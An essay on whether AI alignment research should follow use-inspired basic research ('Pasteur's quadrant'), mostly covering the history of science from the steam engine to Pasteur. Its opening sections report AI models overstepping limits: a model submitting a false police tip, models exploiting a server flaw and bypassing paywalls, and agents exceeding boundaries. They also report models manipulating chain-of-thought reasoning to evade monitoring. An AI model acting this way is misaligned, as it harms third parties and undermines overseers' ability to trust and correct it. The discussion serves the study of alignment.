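# Use-inspired basic research and Pasteur's quadrant as a model for AI alignment

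## Why is it hard to decide what alignment researchers should study?

In use-inspired basic research, people seek fundamental understanding but choose their questions with a practical use in mind. The political scientist Donald Stokes placed this kind of research in what he called "Pasteur's quadrant", after Louis Pasteur, who studied microbes partly to solve problems for brewers and doctors. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. Much alignment research happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rest happens in universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Whether these researchers should work in Pasteur's way depends on what kind of problem alignment is.

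### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, submitted a form on a website where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic was running an automated exercise in which the model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", the model wrote. The page gave no description of a perpetrator, and the model had seen nobody. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the company conceded that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*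 (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

No investigator acted on the tip. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) also covers models that ran commands on outside servers through a software flaw and models that got around paywalls. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all the cases minimal. It described most of them as "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task as given works around a restriction when it should stop. Anthropic is changing its training to make this rarer, but calling the pattern persistence doesn't explain why training produced it.

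That question is hard because nobody wrote the rules that determine how Claude acts. Claude runs on a neural network, a program made up of billions of numbers that an automatic training process sets. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained networks. Some break a network into working parts and try to describe what each part computes. According to a December 2025 review of the field by Arb Research, they hope to predict how models will act in novel situations. A researcher with access to the Philadelphia run might ask whether the network represented the page as a real police site or as an exercise without consequences. Each answer would call for a different fix. Developers can also leave the question unanswered and forbid form submissions, or add training examples in which the model stops, then check whether the false tips cease.

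### Three kinds of research

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gives these activities official names in its *Frascati Manual 2015*, which national agencies use to count research spending. The manual defines basic research as theoretical or experimental work done "primarily to acquire new knowledge" about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research is also original investigation in pursuit of new knowledge, but it is "directed primarily towards a specific, practical aim or objective". Experimental development is "systematic work" that builds on research and practical experience, produces further knowledge, and is "directed to producing new products or processes" or to improving existing ones.

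The OECD warns against treating basic research, applied research and development as a sequence, as the linear model does. In that model, basic research leads to applied research and then to products. The OECD notes that development can inform basic research, and that basic research can lead directly to a product.

On these definitions, retraining Claude to leave police forms alone is development. Finding out which kinds of training reduce persistence in general is applied research. Asking why networks extend what they learned in training to new situations in one way rather than another looks like basic research, but hardly anyone in alignment asks it without a use in mind. The OECD calls such work "oriented basic research", a subcategory of basic research that people carry out expecting it to supply a broad base of knowledge for solving recognized problems. The definitions don't settle how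 a researcher should divide effort among these kinds of work, and two things make that decision unusually hard in alignment.

### What would count as a solution?

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors in the field used "a variety of non-equivalent definitions", and offers a glossary without claiming that it is better than others. Its definition of alignment covers a system's behavior, goals and values, but it notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behavior.

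An AI system can behave well on the tasks developers test without having the values they want it to have. In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment, in which a system tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, in which it holds to general principles when its objectives conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar. Developers can test goal alignment on the tasks they have, but value alignment concerns situations that nobody has tried yet, and Pachocki considers it more important in the long run. His example is an incident earlier that year involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents respected a boundary against manipulating people into giving them access, but overstepped others that followed from the spirit of the same training. Pachocki sees the fundamental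 challenge of alignment as whether what a model learned in training generalizes. He adds that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization and is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI.

Other researchers have set different goals. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That model could then do the remaining work of aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work). A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposed about half a dozen independent safeguards, or "bumpers", chosen so that no model could get past all of them at once. The post acknowledges that this plan largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. The founders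 of Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, want those arguments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, cited in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, measures success by the risk that society accepts from nuclear reactors, which would require AI systems to become "millions of times safer".

People who want different things from alignment research could disagree about the value of the same result. Someone who wants to combine many safeguards would see a method that cuts bad behavior by 90% in testing as a major success, but it might be nearly irrelevant to someone who wants to predict how a much stronger model will behave.

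Whether it is irrelevant depends on how far findings from today's models carry over to more capable ones. Researchers disagree about this, though they are looking at much the same evidence. Some of that evidence is hopeful. Anthropic measures alignment by having one model put another through awkward scenarios, such as an imminent shutdown it can avert only by harming people, while a third model judges the transcript. By this measure, its models improved markedly over six months of 2025. Leike reported that one class of failure, in which a model working as an agent acts against the people it works for, fell to essentially zero after some simple additions to the training data. Transformer reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure.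 In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, accepts most of that evidence but draws a different conclusion. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he uses a scale of difficulty devised by his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from the steam engine through the Apollo program to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Hubinger expects developers to succeed if they only have to find visible faults and train them away, which would put alignment at the steam-engine level. He worries that the tests so far cannot show whether alignment is that easy or as hard as the Apollo program, because people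 can still read what models produce and judge whether it is bad. Once a model's work is too complex for people to check, they lose the ground truth that makes trial and error possible. He was still most concerned about long training on tasks such as running a business, where gathering resources and influence helps a model succeed. He thought models had barely faced this danger, and two years earlier he had given it a 20–25% chance of ending in catastrophe.

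Leike concedes that current work is alignment "on easy mode". He wrote that once models pass human level, it would resemble "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". His team spent a good part of 2025 trying to supervise models on hard tasks without clear right answers, but made little progress and does not really know why.

One condition of the easy mode has since begun to weaken. Hubinger called the known failures easy partly because models spelled out their bad intentions in the chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering. Ten months later, Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading that reasoning, because models had become better at manipulating it and could do more without writing any. This is a reason not to assume that the conditions behind the progress of 2025 will last, though it doesn't show that the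 hard regime has arrived.

Most of the field's labor goes into adjusting models by examining and correcting their output. Arb Research guessed that more than 500 full-time staff, mainly at the labs, do this work, and it listed what must be true for the approach to suffice. For instance, dangerous capabilities must be harder to reach than alignment, and models must be poor at deception they have never practiced. It classed the approach as aimed at the average case. Other research programs in the same review aim at a pessimistic or worst case, so two groups can both do excellent work and still have no common test of whose work matters more.

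### How much time is there?

Many researchers don't expect to have fifty years to settle these disputes before superintelligence arrives. Pachocki wrote that, on the present path, the systems of the next few years are likely to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the step to today's reasoning models, and will increasingly drive their own development. He was drawing partly on internal results that outsiders cannot inspect. But he is a chief scientist who was arguing for voluntary slowdowns, so his forecast seems unlikely to be advertising. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years and doubt that alignment will be ready, according to their announcement, which Jack Clark quoted in *Import AI 461* in June 2026. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds today's failures manageable but wants better methods before AI systems start building large parts of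 their successors.

That process has already changed research. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the research code on Leike's team. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff rather than lose their AI assistants. If models can do alignment research, far more work may get done in a few years than before. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), cautioned against counting on this. He expects alignment to take many rounds of experiment, not just "one clever idea" that an automated researcher could supply. He also expects companies to keep deploying AI where more is at stake while people wait for it to solve the problem.

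The best-known case for slower change is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet, and that people should not treat it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made this position more specific in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but the effects on society to come slowly, because people and organizations change slowly. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer, where it has advanced fast, and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They also treat alignment as only one defense among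 several, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

This view gives alignment researchers less time than it might seem to. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a model that a frontier lab uses in its own research within a week, and the lab is the first place alignment has to hold. The rejected papers are better evidence that researchers have time, since AI that cannot do open-ended research cannot take over its own development. But the same weakness would hold back the automated alignment researcher that Leike's plan depends on. A test of this year's agents is also weak evidence of what agents will be able to do in 2028, which is why Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat it.

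### Two years of work

A researcher with two years of funding could build something that helps now, such as a training method that makes a model stop when it meets a restriction. The case for this is that such work succeeds, that labs can use the result at once, and that failures like the one in Philadelphia are happening on real websites. But Hubinger's worry is that she would be perfecting fixes for the easy version of the problem. She may also find that an AI has already done the work. In 2026 Anthropic set Claude to work on ten known alignment failures in other models, and it closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. On deception in a small Google model, it closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. The comparison favors Claude, which made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers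 could not revise their proposals. The result still suggests that failures that are already easy to measure are becoming easier to fix.

Or she could try to find out why such methods work when they do, by studying what in the training or the resulting network makes a model that stops in one setting also stop in another. Hubinger says the hard version of the problem will require a science of generalization, among other things, and an answer could apply to models that nobody has built yet. But she might have nothing usable after two years, and a deadline affects whether that risk is worth taking. If Pachocki is right about theory, she probably won't finish without AI's help.

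The second project need not ignore the first. She could choose which method to explain by asking which one the labs will rely on most, and that would put her in Pasteur's quadrant. Should alignment researchers take use-inspired basic research as their model, rather than building fixes or pursuing theory for its own sake? If so, should a field with unsettled concepts and perhaps little time organize that research like Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, like DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, or like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs?

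## Does technology come from basic science first?

The researcher who spends her two years asking why training methods work hopes that understanding them will later lead to better tools. The linear model is a general account of technical progress based on the same idea. In this model, scientists discover something about nature without a use in mind, other researchers find a use for it, engineers develop a working design, and companies make and sell the product.

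Radio fits this account well. In the 1860s the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote equations for electricity and magnetism which implied that electromagnetic waves could cross empty space. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected such waves in the late 1880s. Guglielmo Marconi was sending telegraph signals with them by the mid-1890s, and his company later sold the service to ships.

| Stage | Takes in | Passes on | Who usually pays |
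|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Earlier knowledge | General laws and findings, openly published | Governments, universities, foundations |
| Applied research | Those findings and a practical problem | A method that solves the problem in the laboratory | Companies, and governments for defense or health |
| Development | The method | A tested design | Companies, or the armed forces for weapons |
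| Production and sale | The design | A product | Companies, which recover the cost from customers |

Nothing travels back up the table. A prototype that fails raises no new question for physicists, and a customer's complaint never reaches the laboratory.

### Useless knowledge and scientific capital

In his 1939 essay *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study, used the invention of radio to argue for leaving scientists alone. He recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose Marconi. Flexner answered that Marconi's contribution to radio was negligible, because Maxwell and Hertz had done the essential work without caring whether anyone could use it.

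Flexner had a point, because no telegraph company in 1865 would have paid for a theory of waves that nobody had detected, and a funder who chose projects for their usefulness would have rejected Maxwell's. But Flexner chose an example he already knew had succeeded. He conceded that much laboratory work would never find a use, but did not count how much. Maxwell was also less detached from practical problems than Flexner suggested. In the 1860s he helped measure the unit of electrical resistance for a committee that British scientists had set up largely because telegraph engineers needed a reliable standard. Some thirty years passed between Maxwell's equations and the first wireless signals.

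Six years after Flexner's essay, Vannevar Bush, who had run the American government's wartime research office, made a related case to the president in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945). Bush wrote that "basic research is performed without thought of practical ends". He thought it produces general knowledge that helps with many practical problems but may not completely solve any of them, and that applied research supplies the complete answers. He called the general knowledge "scientific capital", and basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress". Stokes observed in *Completing the Bush Model* that the remark about practical ends sounds like a definition, and that many later readers wanted to take it as one.

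Bush thought it statistically certain that some fraction of basic research would prove highly useful, though nobody could predict which projects would. He pointed out that many leaders of radar development had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war, and that wartime medicine had drawn on a backlog of earlier findings. These examples show the value of having knowledge and trained people ready for an emergency, but not that each new device needs a new discovery. Bush predicted that industry would "eventually stagnate" if basic research were long neglected, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the table.

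He also recognized that much government science did not fit his two categories. He called it "intermediate in character" because it had practical objectives but involved long fundamental investigations. He gave this little attention because he was worried about money for universities. Their research spending had risen from $20 million to $31 million between 1930 and 1940, while industry's had more than doubled to $240 million. He proposed a federal program that would start at about $10 million a year and might grow to $50 million, with the universities deciding how to do the research. Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950.

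### Why companies underinvest

Bush told the president that industry would not fill the gap, because basic research is "essentially noncommercial in nature". The economist Richard Nelson explained why in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). Suppose a project costs $10 million and its results will be worth a total of $30 million to everyone who uses them, but the company that pays for it can collect only a fifth of that, or $6 million. The company declines because it would lose $4 million, even though society would gain $20 million. A company that captures a fifth of the benefits will fund only projects worth more than five times their cost. The problem is worst for basic research, because its uses are hard to foresee and are often in another industry. Nelson expected companies with many different products to do more basic research, because they have more chances to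 use whatever they find.

Kenneth Arrow reached the same conclusion in 1962 for three reasons. Research is risky, the company can keep only part of the value, and knowledge has increasing returns in use, because once somebody has paid to discover something, any number of people can use it at little further cost. The last reason makes the problem hard to fix, since a company that keeps the value to itself, by patent or secrecy, stops others from using knowledge that would have cost almost nothing to share. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson thought most of his earlier argument had held up, but admitted that companies and universities had found ways to patent basic results, with bad effects.

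Companies can spend a lot on basic research and still spend less than the ideal amount, so recent American figures don't disprove underinvestment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, reported in July 2026 that business now rivals universities as a performer of basic research and the federal government as a funder of it. Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, gives the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as an example of what corporate laboratories can do. Google's researchers developed the transformer and published it in 2017, and OpenAI then built ChatGPT on it. Arrow would have expected the prospect of such benefits to other companies to discourage a company from funding basic research. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) took several theoretical objections to public funding seriously and still found that the evidence supported the general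 presumption of underinvestment.

A frontier lab that discovered why alignment training generalizes would face the same choice. It could publish the result and give it to its competitors for free, or keep it secret and leave their models less safe than they could have been.

### The steam engine

The people who built and improved the early steam engine did not have a correct theory of heat. Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, had an engine pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. In the 1760s James Watt, repairing a model of this engine, realized that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder after the spray cooled it. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot, which cut fuel use by more than half. Mine engineers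 in Cornwall later raised the pressure, and from 1811 they compared their fuel figures in a monthly report.

In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, asked whether such improvements could go on without limit. He imagined an ideal engine that took in heat at one temperature and gave it out at a lower one, with no friction and no heat leaking across uselessly. No engine working between the same two temperatures, he argued, could do better, whatever fluid it used. In its modern form, his result gives the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work:

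maximum efficiency = 1 − (lower temperature ÷ higher temperature)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvin), no engine can exceed 16% efficiency. With steam at 180°C, the limit rises to 31%. The Cornish engineers had learned by trial that high-pressure steam, which is hotter, saved coal. Carnot could explain why, and where the savings had to stop. He did this while believing that heat was an indestructible fluid. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) corrected that mistake around 1850 and built thermodynamics partly on the rest of his work.

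So the engine came more than a century before the theory, and one of the most general laws in physics came from a question about pumps. But the order depends on where the story starts, and a defender of the linear model can reply that this one starts too late. In the mid-1600s Evangelista Torricelli and Otto von Guericke had shown that air has weight and can press hard against a vacuum. In 1690 Denis Papin, once an assistant to the chemist Robert Boyle, built a small cylinder in which condensing steam drew down a piston. Nobody knows how much of this Newcomen had heard. The theory also influenced later engineering. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel, who had studied thermodynamics in Munich, set out to build an engine as close to Carnot's ideal as he could.

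Other cases are less ambiguous. The historian David Edgerton (2008) writes in *The Shock of the Old* that people flew before there was aeronautical engineering, took photographs long before there was a theory of the photographic process, and made solid-state devices before there was solid-state physics. He adds that companies began the scientific study of photography, metals and semiconductors, and that universities followed.

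Chris Olah put the steam engine at the easy end of his scale of difficulty for alignment, and its history suggests why. Engineers could do without a theory for so long because their failures were easy to see. A mine owner could weigh the coal an engine burned, and a burst boiler was obvious to anyone nearby.

### The chain-linked model

In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), the engineer Stephen Kline and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg proposed a replacement for the linear model. Their model puts design at the center, where the linear model has research. Its main chain runs from a possible market to a first design, then to detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and finally sale. The first design may be an invention or a new arrangement of known parts. Feedback runs from every step to earlier ones, and from users to the next round of design.

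In Kline and Rosenberg's model, science lies alongside the whole chain of innovation. Their example is an engineer who wants a car engine to burn less fuel, so she needs to mix fuel and air far more finely than ordinary carburetors can. She first considers whether she knows of a device that does this, then asks colleagues, searches the literature, and goes to the experts. She should start new research only if all of these fail, because it is the slowest and most expensive way to get an answer. Kline and Rosenberg concluded that the idea that research initiates innovation is "wrong most of the time".

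They kept a direct path from new science to new products for the rare cases that create whole industries, such as semiconductors, lasers and genetic engineering. The last path runs from products back to science. Pasteur needed the microscope and Galileo the telescope. Engineers supply questions as well as instruments. Edison, who despised mathematicians, had to pay one to analyze the parallel circuit for his lighting system, and Ludwig Prandtl's work on airflow over wings led to a new branch of mathematics. *More on the Linear Model of Science and Technology* (Klein, 2015) quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who credits Rosenberg with showing that technology gives pure research "much of its agenda".

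In one survey of successful innovations, almost three-quarters reportedly began with a perceived market need and only a quarter with a technical opportunity. American power stations burned seven pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, through a series of small improvements that few people could name. Because these figures concern commercial products, most of them improvements on something that already existed, they are weaker evidence about how new technologies such as the first laser came about.

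Kline and Rosenberg also noticed that people who argue over the value of science often have different sciences in mind. Mechanics has predictive theory, so a designer can calculate before she builds. In 1986 nobody could do that for combustion, new alloys or new drugs, so designers had to build, test, learn and build again. Kline and Rosenberg called this "guided empiricism" and blamed much of the high cost of development on the lack of predictive theory. AI developers likewise train a model, test it and train it again, and alignment also lacks a predictive theory if Pachocki is right that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization.

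### Did anyone believe the linear model?

Kline and Rosenberg called the linear model the generally accepted one since the Second World War, and attributed it to scientists and their spokesmen in general. Edgerton disagreed, writing in the title of a 2004 essay that the linear model "did not exist". He argued that hardly anyone had ever held it, and that scholars of innovation had invented it as something to argue against. Bush's report gives him some support, since it refers to "intermediate" research and makes only a modest claim about eventual stagnation.

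In its second annual report, the NSF described a "technological sequence" of basic research, applied research and development, in which "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding" (quoted in Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear*). The NSF had an obvious interest in saying so, since it was asking for money for basic research, but that doesn't change the fact that it stated this doctrine.

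Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, explains how both sides could have a case. He found that the model had no single author and that three communities built it in turn. Scientists linked basic to applied research, people who studied industry added development, and economists added production and diffusion. One of the economists was Rupert Maclaurin of MIT, who in the 1940s and 1950s described innovation as a series of stages, according to a seminar Godin gave on the same history. Maclaurin had also worked with one of the committees that prepared material for Bush. Godin thinks official statistics have kept the model in use. Governments still count research spending under the OECD's categories, even if the OECD warns against reading them as a sequence.

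People still disagree about how much influence Bush's model has. Kratsios wrote that many federal programs assume basic research happens in universities and development in industry. The Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), a research center, replied in its *Science* (2026) that American policy had been correcting the model since the 1970s through patent reform, joint research centers and industry consortia. The center compared Bush's model to Niels Bohr's early picture of the atom, which was incomplete but helped physicists make progress.

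### The version that survives

In their paper *In Defence of the Linear Model*, the economists Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo asked why a concept that everyone calls false still attracts so much hostility. They suspected that critics were often attacking a caricature. In the version published in 2010, they argued that a refined linear model could absorb many of the criticisms. They also argued that no policy follows from the model without further assumptions.

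Nelson and Arrow supply one of those assumptions. They argue that companies have too little reason to pay for general knowledge, and this holds whether the knowledge comes before the technology or after. Carnot, for example, published his book at his own expense, and engine builders everywhere were free to use it.

Technology does not always come from basic science first, but engineers do draw on a stock of general knowledge that somebody had to produce. They can often get far without adding to it, though a few industries could not have started without new science. Without a theory like Carnot's, nobody can say how much improvement remains. Researchers can produce this knowledge with practical ends in mind. Carnot wanted to know how much work people could get from burning coal, because he thought steam power would decide which nations became rich. He found a law that applies to every heat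 engine, but Bush's definition of basic research excludes his work because it had a practical aim.

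## What is use-inspired basic research?

Carnot's study of heat engines is hard to place on a line from basic to applied research. Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, saw this as a problem with the line, because using it means assuming that research gets less fundamental as it gets more useful. Stokes wrote that this belief was "in tension with the actual experience of science", in a sentence that Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes as the summary of the book. Wolfe (2016), in *Rethinking the basic-applied dichotomy*, points out that the middle of the line is also ambiguous, since it could hold research that contributes to both theory and practice or research that contributes to neither.

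### Two questions

Stokes replaced the line with two yes-or-no questions: is the research a search for fundamental understanding, and is it guided by considerations of use? The possible answers form four cells, and he named three of them after famous people.

| | Use does not guide the work | Use guides the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
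| **Does not seek it** | No name (a field guide to birds) | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr wanted to explain the atom and had no product in mind. Edison wanted working electric lighting he could sell, and cared little about theory beyond what that required. Pettigrew and Cooke (2022) write in *At the nexus of science, engineering, and medicine* that Stokes knew real research varies by degrees, but used yes-or-no categories to keep the scheme simple. They note that even Edison had to learn something about how filaments carry current, because the early bulbs lasted only about fifteen minutes.

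Stokes used the unnamed cell for research that comes from curiosity about particular things, with no general theory or use in view. His example was the systematic recording of markings and numbers behind Peterson's guide to North American birds. He considered calling the cell "Peterson's quadrant" but thought the example too limited to deserve the name. He also thought that such work could prepare the way for research like Bohr's or Edison's.

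Pettigrew and Cooke call the quadrant Stokes left unnamed the "Innominate quadrant" and place new tools and platforms there, including the World Wide Web. That seems wrong on Stokes's definitions, because Tim Berners-Lee built the web so that physicists could share information, which is a use. In *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, a 2026 talk, Tsao proposes "Fermi's quadrant" for work that turns existing knowledge into something people want, such as an atomic bomb. But a bomb is also a use, and Tsao has replaced Stokes's questions with a different one, about whether researchers start from knowledge and end with a use or the reverse.

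### From sour vats to germs

Pasteur began as a chemist who studied crystals. In 1848, after research that no manufacturer had asked for, he announced that racemic acid was a mixture of two mirror-image forms of tartaric acid. He came to believe that only living things produce molecules with this kind of asymmetry.

In 1854 Pasteur became dean of the new science faculty at Lille, in a region full of breweries and distilleries, and the education minister reminded him how much local industry mattered. Two years later Monsieur Bigo, the father of one of his students, asked him for help. Bigo made alcohol from beet juice, but it was turning out acidic and the vats smelled foul. By December Pasteur's wife was writing that he was "immersed in beet juice up to his neck", as the chemist Hervé This recounts in *Louis Pasteur, from physical chemistry to biology* (2022).

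Pasteur found that lactic acid was one of the things spoiling the alcohol. Bigo only needed to keep it out, but Pasteur wanted to know what made it. He reported that whenever sugar turned into lactic acid he found a "lactic yeast", which looked like tiny globules under the microscope, just as brewer's yeast was present when sugar turned into alcohol. He concluded that fermentation was part of the life of these organisms, a view that Justus von Liebig, one of the leading chemists in Germany, disputed. Pasteur was not the first to hold it. *Louis Pasteur* (Cavaillon and Legout, 2022) names seven people who had linked yeast to fermentation before him.

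The idea that microbes caused fermentation raised the question of where the microbes came from. Some naturalists still thought they could arise from lifeless matter. In 1860 the French Academy of Sciences announced a prize for experiments on the question, and Pasteur began working on it. He boiled broth in flasks with long curved necks, an idea of his former teacher Antoine-Jérôme Balard. The necks let air in but kept dust out, and the broth stayed clear. Brewers hadn't asked for this experiment, but the result mattered to them, because killing the microbes in a liquid would do little good if new ones could form there on their own.

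Napoleon III next asked Pasteur for help with French wine, which was spoiling in storage and on long journeys, according to *Louis Pasteur, a child of the Jura, a man for the world*. Pasteur found different microbes in wines with different faults, and solved the merchants' problem by showing that gentle heating, now called pasteurization, would preserve the wine. His finding that a particular microbe goes with a particular fault was more general, and doctors could ask whether particular microbes also go with particular human diseases.

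In 1865 the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, another of Pasteur's former teachers, asked him to deal with a disease of silkworms. Cocoon production had fallen from 25,000 tons a year in 1850 to 5,000. Pasteur admitted that he knew nothing about silkworms, and until 1867 he denied that a parasite caused the disease, although his rival Antoine Béchamp had already suggested one. His method of separating the cocoons worked, but production never rose above 8,000 tons again that century. The work gave him experience with an infectious animal disease, and from 1877 he looked for the germs that cause diseases in livestock and people. He then made vaccines against fowl cholera, anthrax, swine erysipelas and rabies, drawing heavily on other people's earlier work.

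Pasteur usually studied problems that other people brought to him, and he usually answered a more general question than the one they had asked. The flask experiments are an exception, because that problem came from his own earlier results.

### Stokes's second diagram

The table doesn't show change over time. Stokes showed it in a later diagram, which few people cite but Klahr considers more important than the table. The diagram shows pure basic research on the left, leading from existing to improved understanding, and purely applied research and development on the right, leading from existing to improved technology. Use-inspired basic research, in the middle, can start from existing understanding or existing technology and can improve either.

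In this picture, theory and technology can each advance for a long time without the other, as steam engineering did before Carnot. Klahr gives Edison's power networks as an example of technology leading back to theory, since they raised problems that eventually led to abstract mathematics about networks.

Many readers have treated Pasteur's quadrant as the place where everyone should be. Some copies of the table have arrows that Stokes did not draw, pointing to the upper right corner. Klahr quotes two management scholars who wrote in 2007 that faculty interested only in knowledge, or only in use, should probably not be in a professional school. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts that by 2014 an assistant director of the NSF was warning against forcing all basic research into Pasteur's quadrant. Klahr insists that Stokes never ranked the cells and never asked governments to favor one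 of them. Klahr is probably right about the ranking, but Stokes wasn't neutral. He wanted a new bargain between science and government, and he thought that recognizing the importance of use-inspired basic research would make it possible.

### Whose motive?

Stokes sorted research by what inspires it, but inspiration is hard to observe, and even Pasteur's is disputed. Some historians say he turned to fermentation because of the industries around Lille, but Pasteur wrote in 1857 that his research on amyl alcohol had led him to it. Fermentation produces amyl alcohol, and one of the alcohol's two forms rotates polarized light. Pasteur doubted that the sugar could cause this, so he decided to study what the ferment did. In an 1880 lecture, he left out amyl alcohol and said he had come to fermentation through microbes that consumed one form of tartaric acid and left its mirror image.

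Hervé This suggests that Pasteur could have had both industrial and theoretical reasons. That is plausible, and it would put Pasteur in the quadrant named after him. But if the 1857 account were complete, his work on fermentation would have started in Bohr's quadrant, and Bigo's vats would have been little more than a convenient source of material.

The person who pays for research may also have a different motive from the person who does it. A health agency might fund a biologist to study how yeast cells divide, hoping to learn something about cancer, while the biologist only wants to know how cells divide. The project is use-inspired if classified by the agency's motive, but pure basic research if classified by the biologist's. Issues in Science and Technology's *The False Dichotomy* recommends something close to this arrangement, with society's needs determining what gets funded and researchers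 keeping the freedom and flexibility of traditional basic science. A defender of Stokes can accept both classifications, as long as whoever uses the table says whose choice they are describing. For a funder dividing a budget, the relevant choice is which questions to pay for.

When a funder has a category for use-inspired basic research, applicants also have a reason to describe their motives in whatever way fits it. The Swiss National Science Foundation introduced such a category in its main project funding in 2011, and Technopolis, a consultancy, later consulted more than a thousand researchers and other stakeholders to evaluate it.

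Social scientists have mostly measured researchers' motives by asking them. According to Tijssen's *Anatomy of use-inspired researchers* (2018), a series of large surveys over about ten years used Stokes's table to classify individual researchers. In one of these surveys, Amara, Olmos-Peñuela and Fernández-de-Lucio (2019) found that Bohr's profile was the most common among Spanish researchers. But classifying researchers this way is a poor method because one person can do several kinds of research. Pasteur worked on crystals, wine and the origin of microbes, and a single label would leave out some of that work.

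Tijssen proposed replacing the table with a cube, which Leiden University's *Pasteurs Cube* (2018) describes as a three-dimensional framework of research-related activities for studying "use-inspired" academics. Activities are easier to check than motives, because academics can usually say what they did last year more reliably than why they did it. But a framework based on activities can miss the motives Stokes cared about, since two people can do much the same things for different reasons.

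Another approach, used in *Translation Readiness Index* (2026), measures how closely a paper's language resembles that of patented science, without relying on the researcher's testimony. This might identify work near commercial use, but it would be a poor way to find work in Pasteur's quadrant, because an engineer's routine improvement could resemble a patent more closely than Carnot's book did.

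### Discovery and invention

In Issues in Science and Technology's *RIP*, Venkatesh Narayanamurti, Toluwalogo Odumosu and Lee Vinsel argue that Stokes did not go far enough, because he kept the words "basic" and "applied". They think these words, which describe what a researcher wants at the time of the work, reveal too little about what the work will lead to. They prefer "discovery", which creates new knowledge about the world, and "invention", which creates knowledge that results in a tool, device or process for some purpose. Each can lead to more of itself or to the other, in what they call the discovery-invention cycle.

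They trace the cycle through six Nobel Prizes in physics, beginning with the one for the transistor. Engineers later built a kind of transistor in which current flows through a very thin layer. Klaus von Klitzing used these transistors to study how electricity behaves in such a layer, and won the 1985 prize for finding that under certain conditions the voltage rises in uniform steps. Zhores Alferov and Herbert Kroemer invented layered semiconductors that made lasers practical at ordinary temperatures. Horst Störmer and Daniel Tsui combined that work with better methods of growing crystals and found what looked like particles with a third of an electron's charge. In both cases, physicists made a discovery using something others had invented for a different purpose.

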